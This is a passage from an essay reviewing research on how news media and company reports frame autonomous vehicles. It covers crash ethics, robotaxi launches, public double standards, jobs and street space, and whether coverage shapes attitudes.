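*Fatal AV Crashes in Media* (2023), an American analysis of crash stories, used software to group the words in about 210 cases into topics. Words about the investigation and contributing factors, such as "highway patrol" and "early morning", appeared in 83% of cases, and words about the vehicle's behaviour, such as "lane" and "lose control", appeared in 71%. The analysis also counted 142 mentions of Tesla models, so much of this coverage of "AV" deaths probably concerned driver assistance. Crash reports like these describe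 what happened on the road, but police at the scene can't observe the decisions engineers made months earlier.

Schwarz and Faj (2025), in *Public versus individual autonomous mobility and the reference to science*, studied 503 German articles from January 2018 to February 2023. They separated articles about automated buses from those about private cars or autonomous driving in general, and sorted all of them into three frames, or recurring ways of presenting the subject.

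| Frame | Cars and general articles | Public transport |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral traffic and business stories | 33.8% | 42.3% |
| Safety and governance concerns | 41.1% | 7.9% |
| Benefits of science and technology | 25.2% | 49.7% |

The concerns frame, which includes ethical problems, data protection and gaps in regulation, peaked in March 2018 because of the Uber crash and became less common in later years. Coverage of buses probably differed from coverage of cars because Germany's automated buses had not had a major accident. Many of the bus stories were also local papers' announcements of publicly funded trials in their own towns, and such announcements tend to be positive. Of all 503 articles, 87.5% came from regional or local papers. National papers used the concerns frame about twice as often as regional and local papers (54% against 25%).

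The coders agreed less on an article's main topic and overall judgement than on other things, and Schwarz and Faj advise caution with both. But the gap between cars and buses is probably too large for this disagreement to explain.

### Robotaxi launches in the European press

In the largest recent study, *Autonomous Vehicles. A media coverage analysis*, Damjanovski, Caielli and Reitis-Münstermann (2026) collected 2,921 articles from 2024 and 2025 for the European Commission and the European Parliament. The articles came from popular news sites in all 27 EU countries, and their number rose by a third, from 1,251 in 2024 to 1,670 in 2025. Autonomous vehicles were still the subject of only about 9 in every 100,000 articles on those sites.

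Product launches attracted the most attention. The busiest day was 11 October 2024, after Elon Musk presented Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi. The four largest groups of similar articles were all about robotaxi launches or progress in self-driving, and together made up 16.7% of the total. A much smaller peak in June 2024 followed a study that found autonomous vehicles were generally safer than human drivers except when turning or in poor light.

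The researchers then used a machine-learning classifier to look for 14 possible frames. The table gives the four most common frames they report and two of the rarest.

| Frame | Share |
|---|---|
| Capacity and resources | 20.0% |
| Security and defence | 13.2% |
| Health and safety | 6.1% |
| Economic | 5.3% |
| Fairness and equality | 0.3% |
| Morality | 0.2% |

If these are shares of all the articles, the morality frame appeared in about six articles. Coverage of ethical questions in Europe does not seem to have grown by 2025, although some researchers had expected it to grow as the cars became more common. But nobody has run the same classifier on articles from 2016 or 2018, so the figure can't show whether the morality frame has become less common or was always rare.

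The low figure also depends on what counts as moral. A second classifier looked for basic human values in the same articles and found "universalism", which includes concern for everyone's welfare, in 82.5% of them. Both results can be right, because a journalist who writes that robotaxis could help disabled people get around shows concern for welfare without presenting the subject as a moral question. Similarly, an article about a braking failure might be classified as health and safety, although the decision behind the failure was partly ethical.

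The security figure may also be too high because the search terms included "unmanned vehicles" in every EU language, and people use that phrase for military machines as well as cars.

Damjanovski and colleagues classified articles by their translated headlines and rated 47.3% as neutral, 38.2% as positive and 14.4% as negative. Both positive and negative coverage increased modestly in 2025, which they suggest shows that the subject was becoming more polarised. Negative coverage came in short bursts around investigations and protests.

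News stories about launches report how quickly and where the companies are expanding, and they repeat many promises. They don't explain how a vehicle's planning software weighs a passenger's time against the risk to a cyclist.

### What companies write about themselves

Company publications leave out dilemmas almost entirely. Martinho and colleagues read 86 business and technical reports from 29 companies with permits to test autonomous vehicles in California and found no trolley cases, although the companies accepted that crashes would happen. Toyota, for example, wrote that no automated system was likely to prevent crashes entirely.

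Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles that carry no people, came closest to saying publicly whom its vehicles would protect. It wrote that in an unavoidable collision its vehicle could put the safety of people outside ahead of its own contents. This choice is easy for Nuro because the contents are only goods, such as groceries. A robotaxi company that made a similar promise would have to explain it to its passengers. Mercedes-Benz had already drawn public criticism in 2016, after a manager said its self-driving cars would prioritize their occupants.

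Safety and cybersecurity were the issues most companies discussed. Their reports usually described hard situations as "edge cases" and offered technical solutions such as simulation and better sensors. In one report, Intel considered a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car and said the vehicle should travel slowly enough to avoid an accident if a child emerged. This speed rule is a demanding ethical commitment. A car from another company, Waymo, did not meet that standard in Santa Monica in January 2026.

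The companies also disagreed about whether outside instructions should override the vehicle's own decision. Mercedes-Benz and Intel favoured the vehicle's decision, while AutoX let remote operators overrule it. None of the reports discussed fairness or hidden costs.

These reports are for investors, customers and regulators, so they are weak evidence of what engineers discuss among themselves. Martinho and colleagues also left out blog posts and web pages, because companies can change or delete them. Still, by 2020 companies were mostly discussing how to avoid hitting anyone, while the main question for philosophers was whom a car should hit. Neither group wrote much in these publications about how to distribute the remaining risk.

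### Demanding perfection from machines

In his July 2026 essay, Slotkin gives a psychological reason for the double standard he sees in how people treat machines and human drivers. Nearly all drivers believe they are better than average, so they compare an autonomous vehicle with the excellent driver they imagine themselves to be, and strong safety figures don't impress them. He concludes that "being safe and feeling safe are not the same", and that companies have to work separately on making people feel safe, as hospitals have spent thirty years learning to do.

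During a power cut in San Francisco, traffic signals went dark across a third of the city, and Waymo's cars treated the junctions as four-way stops. Some first sent confirmation requests to remote staff, and these arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Videos of stranded cars spread online, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that night without a crash.

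A 2021 survey cited by Schwarz and Faj offers some evidence for the double standard: only 4% of Germans would accept autonomous vehicles that made driving errors comparable to those of humans. But vanity may not be the only reason. A software fault can affect every car in a fleet at once, as the power cut showed, whereas human drivers don't all make the same mistake at the same time. Martinho and colleagues mention another hypothesis, that the public gives more weight to deaths involving autonomous vehicles simply because they are rare. If so, the double standard should fade as the cars become common, even if drivers' opinions of themselves don't change.

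Slotkin's framing draws attention to ordinary road deaths but captures less well the harms that don't injure anyone. For example, a blocked junction harms the people stuck behind it but doesn't appear in a table of injuries per mile.

### Whether cars will ever choose who dies

The engineer David Twohig claims that cars will never choose who dies. The four crashes examined earlier are consistent with his claim if choosing means identifying two people, comparing them and picking a victim. The claim is a useful correction to a decade of headlines about cars programmed to kill.

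But a reader who accepts it could easily conclude that no ethical decisions remain, even though engineers still make them when they choose settings such as how far a car stays from cyclists.

In November 2026, Gleb Tsipursky wrote in Streetsblog, a news site about streets and transport, asking for rules to cover exceptional situations. His request is compatible with Twohig's claim, since a car that never chooses a victim still needs a rule on whether it may cross a solid line to avoid a child. A rule for dark traffic signals might also have kept San Francisco's junctions clear.

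Such rules cover only the exceptions somebody has thought of. If people focus on exceptions in public debate, they may overlook ordinary choices, such as how fast a car should drive past parked cars near a school.

### Jobs and streets

Objections to autonomous vehicles over jobs raise a separate question about who bears the losses from the change, and they were already part of the debate in 2018. Some of the sceptical French tweets complained that certain occupations were being treated unfairly, and 39 of the articles Ouchchy and colleagues studied dealt with job losses or other economic effects of AI, 33 of them in a balanced or neutral tone. The issue had become more concrete by July 2025, when Uber announced plans to add thousands of self-driving cars over six years, in competition with its own drivers. The European study lists this announcement among the main peaks in coverage.

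In *Moral and social ramifications of autonomous vehicles*, Dubljević, Douglas and colleagues studied professional drivers' views in connection with values such as dignity and justice. These drivers would benefit from safer roads like everyone else, but they could also lose their work. A government could compensate them, and the number of lives saved might well justify the change. However, the weights in a vehicle's cost function cannot determine what a displaced taxi driver is owed. Treating autonomous vehicles as a labour issue highlights that loss but can distract from the deaths that human driving causes, including those of people who drive for a living.

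Street-safety critics also ask how much of a city should be given over to cars of any kind. Even a robotaxi that treats every pedestrian perfectly takes up road space. Braun and Randell (2020) argue that advertisers, academics, governments, carmakers, the media and others jointly created the popular vision of the driverless car. If they are right, reporters who ask only how the car should behave have already accepted much of that vision.

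The news has covered such criticism mostly when there was a confrontation to report. About 1.5% of the European articles, or roughly 44, were grouped under protesters attacking Waymo cars in Los Angeles, the same share as investigations of Tesla's Autopilot. One Dutch headline described a battle between residents of Santa Monica and Waymo's taxis. The street framing is valuable because it includes people who live with the cars but never ride in them. But it can lead people to treat all cars as equally bad, even though a city that will have cars anyway has good reason to care which kind injures fewer people.

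### Whether coverage changes attitudes

There is less research on the effects of media coverage than on the coverage itself. Schwarz and Faj summarise the main results. Anania and others (2018) found that people who saw positive headlines were more willing to ride in a driverless vehicle than those who saw negative ones. German headlines became more negative after accidents, so coverage of a crash could plausibly put people off for a while. But the effect of a headline may not last until someone decides whether to take a robotaxi.

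Survey results are more confusing. Myrick and others (2019) found that people who paid more attention to news about autonomous vehicles were less excited and more anxious about them, and also felt they knew more. Among Chinese students, Zhu and others (2020) linked greater mass media use to a stronger intention to use the vehicles, but also to how students perceived the risks. Cause and effect are hard to separate in surveys like these, because people who are already anxious about the vehicles may read more about them.

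Penmetsa and others (2023) analysed more than 1.7 million American articles from 2016 to 2022 and found that coverage peaked in 2018, with spikes of negativity that they attributed to crashes. This is good evidence of how events affect the press, but it doesn't show how the press affected anyone's opinion. *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, by Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, considers another influence on opinion, which is what the company tells the public after a crash.

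Most German articles about autonomous vehicles were neutral or positive, yet in surveys about half of Germans said they would not consider using one. This suggests that the tone of coverage did not largely determine attitudes. People in towns with automated shuttle buses tended to be more favourable. They had read positive local stories about the buses, but they had also seen them and perhaps ridden in one, so it is hard to say how much the newspapers contributed.
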